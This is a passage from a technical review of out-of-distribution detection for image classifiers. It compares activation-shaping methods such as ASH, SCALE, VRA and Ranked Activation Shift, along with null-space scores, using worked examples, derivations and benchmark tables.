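ASH-S succeeds because the activations it prunes matter more to the unfamiliar input's logits. The familiar input loses activations of 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute nothing to class A. The unfamiliar input loses 0.3 and 0.2, its only class-specific evidence, and both its logits fall to 2.2 before scaling. ASH-B does better still because it replaces the unfamiliar input's remaining activations, 4.4 and 1.5, with 3.2 each, which moves activation from a unit that raises both logits to one that affects neither.

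These results depend on the activation pattern and on p, so they don't show which method is better in general. If only the largest activation is above t, SCALE correctly gives the familiar input a higher score than the unfamiliar one (11.31 versus 11.21), but ASH-S now gives it a lower score (9.42 versus 10.11).

### Results on ImageNet

Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on the same ResNet-50 and OOD datasets that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct. Xu and colleagues later introduced SCALE.

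| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| ASH-P | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| ASH-B | 22.73% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S | 22.80% | 95.12% |
| SCALE | 20.05% | 95.71% |

ASH-P, which discarded the lowest 60% of activations, improved on the plain energy score but did much worse than ReAct. ASH-B, ASH-S and SCALE produced the large gains, though these were uneven across datasets. ASH-S had an FPR95 of 11.93% on Textures, compared with 47.30% for ReAct, but it did worse than ReAct on SUN and Places.

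Scaling also helps MSP because it widens the gaps between logits. ASH-S reduced the FPR95 of MSP on ImageNet from 64.76% to 37.86%, a much larger reduction than MSP had from clipping.

One experiment suggests that the exact sizes of the remaining activations matter less than which units they belong to. After pruning 65% of the activations, Djurisic and colleagues replaced each remaining one with a random number between 0 and 10. AUROC was 90.80%, well above the energy score's 86.17%, and classification accuracy was 72.16%. With 90% pruned, AUROC was 87.88%, but the FPR95 of 59.35% was slightly worse than that of plain energy.

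### The argument for scaling without pruning

Xu and colleagues argue that pruning hurts detection and scaling helps it. Both effects depend on Q_p/Q, the share of the total activation held by the units above t. Pruning removes the rest, 1 − Q_p/Q. If the top units hold a smaller share for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, pruning removes a larger fraction of the activation from ID inputs, which should bring the two groups' scores closer together. But r = Q/Q_p is then larger for ID inputs, so scaling multiplies their activations by more and should move the scores apart.

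Their proposition gives a condition for this. It assumes that the activations of ID and OOD inputs follow rectified Gaussians, with means μ and standard deviations σ before ReLU. If

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sigma_{\text{ID}}} > \frac{\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma_{\text{OOD}}}$$

then there is a range of percentiles for which

$$\frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}} < \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}}$$

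A high mean relative to the spread makes activations more equal, so the largest ones stand out less. For a vector with many activations, the share can be written out. With γ = μ/σ, p as a fraction, and z_p the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, it is approximately

$$\frac{Q_p}{Q} \approx \frac{\gamma(1-p)+\varphi(z_p)}{\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma)+\varphi(\gamma)}$$

as long as t is above zero. At p = 0.85, the top 15% of activations hold 35% of the total for γ = 1 and 44% for γ = 0.5. The corresponding ratios r are 2.83 and 2.26, and the multipliers 16.9 and 9.6. In this model, an ID input with γ = 1 would outscore an OOD input with γ = 0.5 even if the OOD input's largest logit were 70% higher.

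The proof in the paper relies on two approximations that are poor for such values. It drops a term that makes up half of the average activation at γ = 0.5, and it uses a first-order expansion in a quantity that should be small but exceeds 1.5. The conclusion holds without these approximations, since differentiating the formula above with respect to γ shows that the share falls as γ rises, at every percentile for which t is positive. Within the model, the result is therefore stronger than the proposition. It also applies in reverse, so OOD inputs get the larger multiplier if they have the higher μ/σ.

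The step from activations to scores has the same gap as in the ReAct derivation. In the two-class example, pruning removes 10% of the familiar input's total activation and 8% of the unfamiliar input's, so by this argument it should make detection worse. But the familiar input's energy score falls by only 0.03 and the unfamiliar input's by 0.25, because the classifier gives the pruned activations different weights.

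### Evidence from the ImageNet ResNet-50

For the ResNet-50, Xu and colleagues found a higher μ/σ on ImageNet than on any of the five OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. The ratio r was also clearly higher for ImageNet than for iNaturalist. Their detection results on these sets fit the claim that pruning is unnecessary:

| Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 76.18% |
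| Largest logit | 76.46% | 89.58% | 76.18% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 75.58% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 76.18% |

Multiplying all logits by the same large constant would turn the energy score into a multiple of the largest logit. The row for the largest logit shows that it detects OOD images hardly better than energy, so nearly all of SCALE's gain must come from the differences in r between inputs.

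Dropping the pruning step improved AUROC by 1.73 points on the near-OOD sets but only by 0.06 points on the far-OOD sets. On Textures, ASH-S remained slightly better, at 97.87% against 97.63%.

The choice of p matters more. Between p = 65 and p = 85, SCALE's AUROC rose from 79.31% to 81.36% on near-OOD sets and from 94.43% to 96.53% on far-OOD sets. At p = 95, it fell to 73.40% and 93.28%. Xu and colleagues suggest that r becomes unreliable at this percentile because it depends on only about 102 of 2,048 activations. They also point to a factor in their proof, C(p) = φ(z_p)/(1 − p), which they plot as dropping sharply near p = 0.95. But the formula keeps growing, from 1.55 at 0.85 to 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99, so this factor cannot explain the decline.

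Xu and colleagues report that AUROC declines steadily as pruning alone becomes more aggressive, but other ImageNet measurements conflict with the claim that pruning hurts. Djurisic and colleagues improved AUROC by almost 3 points with pruning alone, and Guglielmo and Masana found a gain of 1.4 points on the OpenOOD sets. Moderate pruning seems to raise a ResNet-50's AUROC slightly when nothing else changes the activations, and to lower it slightly when scaling is already in use.

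### Where the condition fails

Guglielmo and Masana checked the condition on μ/σ in the four main setups of OpenOOD: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All four networks have non-negative features. The condition failed in three of the four setups. They then subtracted the ID share Q_p/Q from the OOD share at each percentile. Wherever the condition failed, the difference was negative at most percentiles, so OOD inputs had the larger r. They conclude that, in these setups, pruning separates ID and OOD inputs better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles.

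The three setups are probably those with the ResNet-18, where OOD images have weaker top activations and stronger low activations than ID images. This spreads their activation more evenly and raises r.

The share of activation that pruning removes is still not a detection result. Guglielmo and Masana also measured AUROC, with the best percentile for each method:

| ID set and network | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
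|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 82.90% | 85.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 81.52% | 81.29% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 90.51% | 90.29% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 89.68% | 90.42% |

Pruning alone beats SCALE only on CIFAR-10, where leaving the activations unchanged works better than either. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, SCALE improves on the energy score even though the condition on μ/σ probably fails. This may be because the tuned percentile lies where the two shares are nearly equal, or because average shares don't show how r and the largest logit combine in individual images. The condition helps explain the failure on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't reliably predict whether scaling will work.

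In the table, ASH-S and SCALE are within a point of each other in three setups, and neither is consistently ahead. Whether to scale at all makes a bigger difference. SCALE scores more than 6 points above energy on ImageNet but almost 5 points below it on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues, using a DenseNet-101 and different OOD sets, found that SCALE raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 92.53% to 96.16%, so the loss isn't inherent to CIFAR-10.

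### What negative features do to the ratio

When features can be negative, r no longer measures how widely the activation is spread, because positive and negative values can cancel in Q. For example, if the features are (2.0, 1.0, −1.5, −1.8) and we keep the top two, all four sum to Q = −0.3 and the top two sum to 3.0, so r = −0.1. The multiplier is then exp(−0.1) = 0.90, which shrinks the activations.

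Networks that apply LayerNorm just before the classifier come close to a case where SCALE would do nothing. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of an input's activations, so they sum to zero until the layer applies its learned scale and shift. At that point, r would be 0 and the multiplier 1 for every input. The learned scale and shift make the sum nonzero, but it then depends on the signs of these parameters as well as on the spread of the activations.

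Kim and colleagues confirmed that r does not separate ID from OOD images in two transformers with negative features, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, where it was sometimes higher for OOD images. In a ResNet-50, r was clearly higher for ID images. Pruning by value is also questionable when features can be negative, because an activation of −1.8 is among the first removed even though it may affect the logits more than an activation of 1.0.

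### Two repairs

LTS (logit scaling, 2025) applies ReLU to the features only when computing r, so negative values count as zero in that step. The network still computes the logits from the original features, negative values included. LTS then multiplies these logits, biases included, by r², so the predicted class cannot change.

The October 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues replaces every activation by its absolute value in the computation of r:

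$$r_{\text{abs}}=\frac{\sum_i |h_i|}{\sum_{i:\,|h_i|>t_{\text{abs}}}|h_i|}$$

where t_abs is the p-th percentile of the absolute values. The multiplier exp(r_abs) then applies to the original features, as in SCALE. They chose absolute values because, in most of the networks they examined, OOD images had more extreme activations than ID images on both sides of zero. If all features are non-negative, r_abs equals r.

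LTS sets negative features to zero, so (2.0, 1.0, −1.5, −1.8) becomes (2.0, 1.0, 0, 0). With two activations kept, r is 3.0/3.0 = 1, whatever the negative values are. The absolute version uses magnitudes instead, so the two largest are 2.0 and 1.8, r_abs is 6.3/3.8 = 1.66, and the multiplier is 5.25.

Kim and colleagues compared the repairs on seven ImageNet networks with negative features, using the five OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5. The averages over the seven networks are as follows:

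| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 69.96% | 74.92% |
| SCALE | 63.65% | 82.69% |
| SCALE with ReLU in the ratio | 76.29% | 67.75% |
| LTS | 77.24% | 65.49% |
| SCALE with absolute values in the ratio | 80.59% | 62.34% |

Without a repair, SCALE performs worse than the energy score it is meant to improve. With either repair it performs better, and absolute values give an AUROC about 4 points higher than ReLU does. More than a third of that advantage comes from one network, EfficientNet-B1, where the AUROC was 80.89% with absolute values and 67.30% with ReLU. On DeiT3-B, absolute values left SCALE's AUROC unchanged at 80.49%, while LTS reached 82.04%. Neither repair helps on a ResNet-50, where the AUROC was 90.24% for SCALE and 90.12% for LTS.

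### Adding other information to the multiplier

SCALE uses the same percentile for every input. Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, lets it vary with an estimate of how unfamiliar the input is. The estimate relies on the observation that a slight change to an image alters its largest activations more if the image is OOD. AdaSCALE works as follows:

1. Compute how strongly each pixel value influences the logit of the predicted class, and slightly change a small share of the values with the least influence.
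2. Run the changed image through the network and add up the absolute changes in the activations that were largest for the original image.
3. Multiply this sum by a weight and add the sizes of the top activations in the changed image. They tend to be higher for ID images and so moderate the estimate.
4. Compare the result with those of some ID validation images. A high rank indicates an OOD input.
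5. Use a low percentile for inputs with a high rank and a high percentile for those with a low rank, then compute r as before.

A low percentile counts more activations in Q_p and so makes r smaller. In the two-class example, if AdaSCALE counts one activation for the familiar input and two for the unfamiliar one, the familiar input scores 11.31 and the unfamiliar one 7.95, which is the correct order by a wide margin. If the estimate is wrong and the counts are swapped, the familiar input scores 7.27 and the unfamiliar one 11.21, a far worse error than SCALE makes when it counts two activations for both.

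Regmi found that ten validation images are enough for step 4 and that choosing the pixels at random works about as well as choosing those with the least influence. The method requires more computation than SCALE because it needs a second pass through the network and, in its standard form, a gradient.

For a ResNet-50, Regmi reports that AdaSCALE improves on SCALE's FPR95 by 12.95% on near-OOD sets and 16.79% on far-OOD sets. These must be relative reductions, because Xu and colleagues measured a far-OOD FPR95 of 16.53% for SCALE, which is too low to fall by 16.79 points. Later results differ on whether AdaSCALE outperforms SCALE. Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 91.62% for the version that scales activations and 90.42% for SCALE. Kim and colleagues measured 88.85% for that version, 89.81% for one that scales logits, and 90.24% for SCALE. AdaSCALE has a clearer advantage on the seven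 networks with negative features. In the tests of Kim and colleagues, the version that scales activations averaged 81.08% on these networks, slightly more than SCALE with absolute values.

Catalyst (2026) uses additional information from an earlier point in the network. Many convolutional networks compute each entry of the feature vector by averaging one channel's values over all positions in the image. A channel with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and another with 4, 0, 0 and 0 both average 1, although the second has a higher maximum and standard deviation. According to Kim and colleagues, Catalyst computes a scaling factor from such channel statistics before the averaging discards them. They left it out of their comparison because it cannot be applied directly to networks without this averaging step, such as ViT.

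Kim and colleagues also add a correction of their own to r_abs, based on the classifier's weights. Each activation, multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, either raises or lowers that class's logit. They define anti-coherence, A, as the negative contributions' share of the total absolute contribution, and use

$$r_{\text{anti}} = r_{\text{abs}} - \lambda A$$

as the exponent. If the contributions to a logit are 3, 1 and −2, then A = 2/6 = 0.33. With λ = 3, the value they selected for the ResNet-50, this reduces the multiplier by a factor of exp(−1) = 0.37. OOD images tended to have a higher A in all the networks that they examined, so the correction usually penalizes them more.

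On the seven networks with negative features, the correction raised the average AUROC from 80.59% to 84.22%. The gain on the ResNet-50 was only 0.41 points. On CIFAR-10, the corrected method reached 91.62%, against 86.21% for SCALE and 89.64% for energy. The CIFAR-10 network has non-negative features, so taking absolute values changes nothing, and the improvement must come from the anti-coherence term and the new choice of p. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached only 79.38%, below SCALE (80.64%) and about the same as plain energy (79.48%).

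## Shaping functions derived from theory or from a reference profile

ReAct and ASH came from trying an operation, finding that it helped and then looking for an explanation. Other researchers first define what good separation of ID and OOD inputs would mean, then solve for the function that achieves it. The resulting functions are element-wise, meaning that they change each activation based only on its own value. Ranked Activation Shift replaces every input's activation values with those of an average ID input, so it needs no such function.

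### VRA

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, wanted to know whether clipping is the best way to widen the gap between the average ID activation and the average OOD activation. VRA stands for Variational Rectified Activation. For an activation h, they look for the function g that minimizes

$$E_{\text{in}}\big[(g(h)-h)^2\big]-2\lambda\big(E_{\text{in}}[g(h)]-E_{\text{out}}[g(h)]\big)$$

where E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD activations. The second term rewards a wide gap, the first penalizes changes to ID activations, and λ sets the balance between them. The contribution of one activation value doesn't depend on what g does to other values, so the best g(h) follows from setting the derivative to zero separately at each h:

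$$g^*(h)=h+\lambda\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{out}}(h)}{p_{\text{in}}(h)}\right)$$

p_in(h) and p_out(h) are the densities of the value h among ID and OOD activations. At λ = 0.5, a value that is three times as common in OOD inputs as in ID inputs drops by 1, and a value that never occurs in OOD inputs rises by 0.5.

A deployed system doesn't know the OOD density. Xu, Lian and colleagues therefore estimated both densities for a ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the ID set and iNaturalist, SUN or Places as the OOD set. In all three cases, the best function lowered the smallest and the largest activations and raised those in between. VRA approximates it with a lower threshold ℓ and an upper threshold u:

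$$\text{VRA}(h)=\begin{cases}0 & h<\ell\\ h & \ell\le h\le u\\ u & h>u\end{cases}$$

A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to the middle range. Each unit's thresholds are fixed percentiles of its ID activations. With ℓ = 0, the function reduces to ReAct's clipping, except that ReAct uses one cap for all units. In the two-class example, thresholds of 0.5 and 2 for every unit give the familiar input a score of 2.53 and the unfamiliar one 1.69. The difference of 0.84 is larger than the 0.61 from clipping at 2 alone.

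On the four OOD sets used for ReAct, the ResNet-50's average FPR95 was 31.43% with ReAct, 25.49% with VRA and 23.31% with VRA+. Xu, Lian and colleagues report that VRA outperforms earlier post-hoc methods, but they compare it with ASH-P, the weakest variant of ASH. ASH-S was slightly better than VRA+, at 22.80%. Xu, Lian and colleagues reached 18.63% with a version of their method that adds the sum of the shaped activations to the energy score, and so uses the feature vector directly as well as through the logits.

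They also applied the exact formula, with densities estimated from the ID and OOD test data. FPR95 fell to 3.50%, which they take as a sign that better approximations could bring large gains. When the densities were estimated from a random 1% of the data, FPR95 was 13.09%. Part of the difference is probably because the first version estimates densities from the same images it scores. Both versions need examples of the OOD data they are meant to detect.

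The usual VRA shape sets every negative activation to zero, so it is unsuitable for a vision transformer (ViT), whose features are often negative. Xu, Lian and colleagues changed the objective to treat positive and negative activations symmetrically. The best function for a ViT then raised small magnitudes and lowered large ones. Their approximation multiplies activations between −1 and 1 by 1.5 and clips the rest to −1 or 1. It raised the AUROC of a ViT-B/16 from 74.30% to 85.76%, compared with 80.74% for ReAct.

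### Optimal shaping without OOD data

VRA's objective leaves out the classifier's weights, so it treats an activation the same way whether it raises or lowers the highest logit. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, include the weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the range between the 0.1th and the 99.9th percentile of all ID activations and divide it into K = 100 intervals of equal width.
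2. For each ID training image, multiply every activation by its weight for the class with the highest logit. Add up the products within each interval to get a vector I of K contributions.
3. Average I over the training images and compute a factor θ_k for each interval.
4. Multiply each activation of a new input by the factor of its interval, and compute the logits and the score as usual.

Apart from the bias, the contributions in I add up to the highest logit. If the same class stays on top, the shaped logit is θ · I, and the ideal factors solve

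$$\max_\theta\; \theta\cdot\big(E_{\text{in}}[I]-E_{\text{out}}[I]\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta\|=\sqrt K$$

The constraint is needed because multiplying all factors by 10 would widen the gap tenfold without improving detection. The solution points in the same direction as the difference between the two average vectors.

To avoid needing OOD data, Zhao and colleagues drop the second average:

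$$\theta^*=\sqrt K\,\frac{E_{\text{in}}[I]}{\|E_{\text{in}}[I]\|}$$

They argue that OOD images similar to ID images have an average vector that points in nearly the same direction as the ID average, and that very different images have a short average vector because their highest logits are low. If the OOD average were exactly half the ID average, subtracting it would leave half the ID average. The constraint would then restore the length, so the factors would be the same as without the subtraction.

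We can use the familiar input from the two-class example as the training set, with the intervals 0–1, 1–3 and 3–5. Its activations in these intervals contribute 0.4, 2.0 and 0 to class A, which gives factors of 0.34, 1.70 and 0. The unfamiliar input's activation of 4.4 falls in the last interval, so it becomes zero. The energy scores are 3.57 for the familiar input and 0.78 for the unfamiliar one. Large activations get a low factor here only because the ID data has none. More generally, an interval's factor depends on both how many ID activations fall into it and how useful they are.

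Zhao and colleagues tested the shortcut on a ResNet-50 with eight OOD sets. On seven of them, the AUROC without OOD data was within 0.4 points of the AUROC with factors computed from the OOD set itself. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the AUROC was 59.33% with the shortcut and 70.19% with the factors computed from ImageNet-O. The average ID and OOD vectors for this set had nearly the same direction, as the argument predicts for difficult images, and the OOD vector was 91% as long as the ID vector. Subtracting it removes most of what the two vectors share and leaves mainly their small difference in direction. The published lengths and cosines imply that the ideal factors for ImageNet-O are about 50 degrees away from the ID average, versus about 12 degrees for iNaturalist. The shortcut is therefore least reliable for the OOD images that are hardest to detect.

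With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the ideal factors resemble those of ReAct, VRA and BFAct (a smoother form of clipping). The main difference is that the ideal factors reverse the sign of small activations, which VRA sets to zero. The similarity is between curves plotted for the same kind of network that the earlier methods were designed for. The derivation doesn't cover ASH, because how ASH changes an activation depends on the whole vector.

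Most of the improvement came with ten or fewer intervals. Even with a single interval, which only sets the top and bottom 0.1% of activations to zero, the method performed much better than the plain energy score.

### The information-theoretic framework

Both derivations above compare averages, although two distributions can have different averages and still overlap heavily. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extending a 2025 conference paper, compare whole distributions. Let H be an activation, H̃ its shaped version, and Y a label that is 0 for ID and 1 for OOD inputs. They minimize

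$$L=-D(\tilde H)+\alpha\big[I(H;\tilde H)-\beta\,I(\tilde H;Y)\big]$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ID and OOD distributions of H̃, summed over both directions, and is large when the distributions differ strongly. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. The expression in brackets, known as the information bottleneck, favours a shaped activation that keeps little of the original except what helps to tell ID from OOD. Without this term, in a simple Gaussian case that Mondal and colleagues work through, stretching the activations further would always reduce the loss, so there would be no best function.

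H̃ is random in this framework. Its average f(h) corresponds to the shaping functions of other methods. The loss has no closed-form solution, so Mondal and colleagues treat the activations as independent, assume a Gaussian for ID activations and find f by gradient descent. The result depends on the distribution they assume for OOD activations and on α, the weight of the bottleneck:

| Assumed OOD distribution | Weight α | Shape of f for positive activations | Similar to |
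|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | high | rises, then stays flat | ReAct |
| Gaussian | low | rises, then falls | the function of Zhao and colleagues |
| Laplace, with heavier tails | higher values flatten the top | zero, then rises, then levels off | VRA, pruning in ASH |
| Variant of the inverse Gaussian | high or low | near zero, then rises, then flat or falling | VRA, pruning in ASH |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that VRA and ASH implicitly assume heavier-tailed OOD activations than ReAct does. In a ResNet-50, the measured activations looked Gaussian for ID images and Laplacian for OOD images, which is consistent with VRA's success in pruning small values. In a ViT-B/16, both looked Gaussian. These matches are qualitative, and because the distribution and weight can be chosen freely, the framework could probably reproduce many other shapes. The framework recovers ASH's pruning but not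 the multiplier that ASH computes from the whole activation vector.

Since the OOD distribution is unknown in practice, Mondal and colleagues use a function made of three straight segments, with a possible jump after the first, instead of using any of these solutions directly. An automatic search selects its seven parameters using ID validation images and a set of OOD images, which were random noise in the tests below. All methods use the energy score, and the results are averages over the same eight OOD sets.

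| Method | ResNet-50: FPR95 | AUROC | ViT-B/16: FPR95 | AUROC | ViT-L/16: FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 60.97% | 81.01% | 73.96% | 67.65% | 74.89% | 70.11% |
| ReAct | 42.29% | 86.54% | 73.82% | 76.86% | 76.16% | 81.07% |
| VRA | 37.97% | 88.58% | 98.39% | 35.66% | 99.58% | 16.70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 39.75% | 88.56% | 69.52% | 82.66% | 78.57% | 82.94% |
| Mondal and colleagues | 35.82% | 89.36% | 67.73% | 81.06% | 66.67% | 83.92% |

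The seven-parameter function has the lowest FPR95 on all three networks. The search minimized FPR95, which may be why the function does less well by AUROC on the ViT-B/16. VRA, used here without its ViT modification, ranks most OOD images above ID images on both transformers.

Mondal and colleagues also report that their function is the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on all the OpenOOD benchmarks, but the 21 don't include SCALE. On ImageNet, their function reached an AUROC of 89.00%, below the 90.42% that Guglielmo and Masana measured for SCALE. On CIFAR-10, where SCALE does badly, it reached 91.40%, compared with 90.00% for energy and 89.31% for VRA. The function's shape was found by a search that used OOD images, so these results are stronger evidence that a flexible function is useful than that the theory is right.

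### Ranked Activation Shift

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), by Guglielmo and Masana, has no threshold or percentile to tune. It works as follows:

1. Sort the activations of each ID sample image from largest to smallest.
2. Average the sorted vectors. The result is a profile μ, whose first entry μ_1 is the average largest activation, μ_2 the average second largest, and so on.
3. For a new input, replace its largest activation with μ_1, its second largest with μ_2, and so on, leaving every value in the position of the activation it replaces.
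4. Compute the logits and the energy score.

Suppose the profile in the two-class example is (2.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1). The familiar input (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) already has these values, so it keeps its score of 2.55. In the unfamiliar input (0.3, 0.2, 4.4, 1.5), 4.4 becomes 2.0, 1.5 becomes 0.8, 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.2 becomes 0.1. The new vector is (0.2, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8), with logits of 1.2 and 1.1 and an energy score of 1.84, so the familiar input now correctly scores higher.

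After this step, all inputs have the same activation values and differ only in which unit has which value. An input with very faint activations in the same order as the familiar input's would also score 2.55. RAS works with negative features because it uses only their order. It lowers the ResNet-50's classification accuracy only slightly, from 76.17% to 76.04%. A profile built from only a few ID images can improve on the plain energy score, and the images need not come from the training set.

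Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with energy, ReAct, DICE (which removes weights instead of activations), the ASH variants and SCALE on eight combinations of dataset and network. RAS had the best FPR95 in seven of them and the best AUROC in five. This is a strong result because RAS has no settings to tune, while the other shaping methods used settings tuned on OOD images. The clear exception was the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where RAS reached an AUROC of 86.55%, slightly below ReAct and almost 4 points below SCALE.

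### Moving activations only up or only down

To find out why RAS works, Guglielmo and Masana split it into two versions, one that only lowers activations above the profile, as in the ImageNet experiment discussed with ReAct, and one that only raises activations below it. Across the 22 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in the four main OpenOOD setups, lowering alone improved AUROC in all 22 and raising alone improved it in 17. The explanation offered for ReAct, that clipping removes abnormally high activations, cannot account for the gains from raising.

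They attribute the improvement mainly to a narrower spread of scores, but a narrower spread alone doesn't raise AUROC. Halving every score halves the spread, but it also halves the gap between the ID and OOD averages, so AUROC stays the same. The ratio of gap to spread is more informative. The table gives this ratio, calculated from their averages, with the spread taken as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations.

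| Activations moved | CIFAR-10: gap/spread | AUROC change | ImageNet: gap/spread | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | | 0.96 | |
| Up only | 1.34 | +0.13 | 1.08 | +2.17 |
| Down only | 1.47 | +1.53 | 1.13 | +2.01 |
| Both | 1.32 | +0.20 | 1.21 | +2.86 |

On ImageNet, the gap between ID and OOD scores stays about the same or narrows slightly while the spread falls considerably, so all three versions help. On CIFAR-10, raising activations increases the scores of OOD images by 0.77 on average and those of ID images by only 0.23. This cancels most of the benefit of the narrower spread, and the full method, which moves activations in both directions, does worse than lowering alone. On house numbers (SVHN), it reduces AUROC by 2.97 points. The full method is the best version on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with average gains of 1.53 and 2.45 points.

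### Three descriptions of OOD activations

ReAct's theory describes OOD activations as having unusually large peaks. Guglielmo and Masana summarize SCALE as assuming that OOD activations have a lower mean than ID activations but the same variance. Their own ranked profiles show higher peaks for OOD than for ID images on ImageNet, but lower ones on CIFAR-10. Weak activations are lower for OOD images on ImageNet and higher on CIFAR-10.

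Outsized peaks and a lower mean are compatible, but not if the variance is the same. Lowering the mean of a Gaussian without changing its width lowers the activation at every rank, including the top. Peaks can rise while the mean falls only if the OOD distribution is also wider. Some invented values for rectified Gaussians illustrate this:

| Activations | μ | σ | μ/σ | Mean after ReLU | Value that 2% exceed |
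|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| OOD, wider | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1.70 |
| OOD, narrower | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 1.15 |

The wider OOD distribution matches the ImageNet pattern. It has higher peaks, as ReAct's theory requires, and a lower μ/σ, the only condition in SCALE's proposition. It also has more near-zero and very large values than the ID distribution, so VRA's formula lowers both. The four descriptions therefore agree for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the network on which most of these methods were developed.

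The narrower OOD distribution matches the CIFAR-10 pattern. Its mean is also lower than the ID mean, but its peaks are lower and its μ/σ is higher, so neither ReAct's explanation nor SCALE's condition holds. VRA's formula would lower the middle values and raise the extremes here, the reverse of the shape VRA uses. A lower OOD mean alone therefore doesn't show whether clipping or scaling will help.

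Sun and colleagues supported the idea of outsized peaks with each unit's average activation across images, which can give a different picture from ranked profiles. Suppose two ID images have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), and two OOD images both have (3, 1). The unit averages are even for ID data (2, 2) and uneven for OOD data (3, 1), the same pattern Sun and colleagues observed on iNaturalist. But the largest activation is 4 in each ID image and 3 in each OOD image, so a cap at 3 would reduce only the ID activations. Uneven unit averages for OOD data are therefore compatible even with the CIFAR-10 pattern. Clipping depends on the sizes of individual activations, which the ranked profiles show more directly.

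The CIFAR-10 pattern may also be specific to the network. For a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, Xu, Lian and colleagues found activation distributions similar to those of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and VRA raised the average AUROC from 94.57% to 96.47%. Zhao and colleagues also used a DenseNet-101 but tested it on more OOD datasets, and found that VRA lowered the AUROC slightly, from 93.51% to 92.77%.

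## Adding a virtual logit from the feature residual

The fourth activation in the two-class example has zero weight for both classes, so clipping it doesn't change either logit, and SCALE counts it only as part of the input's total activation. ViM (Virtual-logit Matching), which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, uses such activations directly. It computes an extra logit from the part of the feature vector that is usually small for training images.

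### What the last layer discards

Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of the C classes, so that the logits are Wh + b. The classifier null space is the set of all vectors v with Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to the features changes no logit, however long the vector is:

$$W(h+\lambda v)+b = Wh+b \quad\text{for every }\lambda$$

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, saw this as a source of confident mistakes. They added noise from a network's null space to an image, which visibly corrupted it, but the network could not distinguish the result from the original. Adding a null-space vector to the input of a linear layer leaves that layer's output exactly unchanged. Cook and colleagues also apply this argument to images whose features fall in the null space of a later layer, but it doesn't hold there in general, because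 adding two images doesn't add their features.

Every feature vector splits into a combination of the class weight vectors, which determines the logits, and a perpendicular null-space part, which doesn't affect them. Below, the size of a vector means its Euclidean length.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 4.4, 1.5) |
| Part that determines the logits | (1.9, 0.1, 1.0, 0) | (1.68, 1.58, 1.63, 0) |
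| Null-space part | (0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1) | (−1.38, −1.38, 2.77, 1.5) |
| Size of the null-space part | 0.26 | 3.71 |

The null-space part contains more than the fourth activation. Raising the third activation by 1 adds 0.5 to both logits, but so does the shorter step of raising each of the first three by 1/3. The difference between the two steps, (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3, 0), does not change the logits, so it lies in the null space. This is why most of the unfamiliar input's 4.4 is in the null space even though the third activation has nonzero weights.

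NuSA (null space analysis), the score of Cook and colleagues, is the share of the vector's length that remains after removing the null-space part:

$$\text{NuSA}(h)=\frac{\|h_W\|}{\|h\|}$$

where h_W is the part that determines the logits. A high value means a familiar input. The familiar input scores 0.99 and the unfamiliar one 0.61, which correspond to angles of 7 and 53 degrees between the feature vector and the space spanned by the class weights.

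NuSA began as a training method. Cook and colleagues added the ratio to the training loss so that the network would move everything into the null space except what it needed to recognize the training classes. They then rejected test inputs with a low ratio. They tested this on CIFAR-10, treating some of the ten classes as known and the rest as outliers, with a small fully connected network on top of features from a WideResNet. Classification accuracy was nearly the same with and without the extra term. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA detected outliers better than several dedicated algorithms but worse than the best three. This result probably overstates how well NuSA detects outliers, because the WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes, including the supposed outliers.

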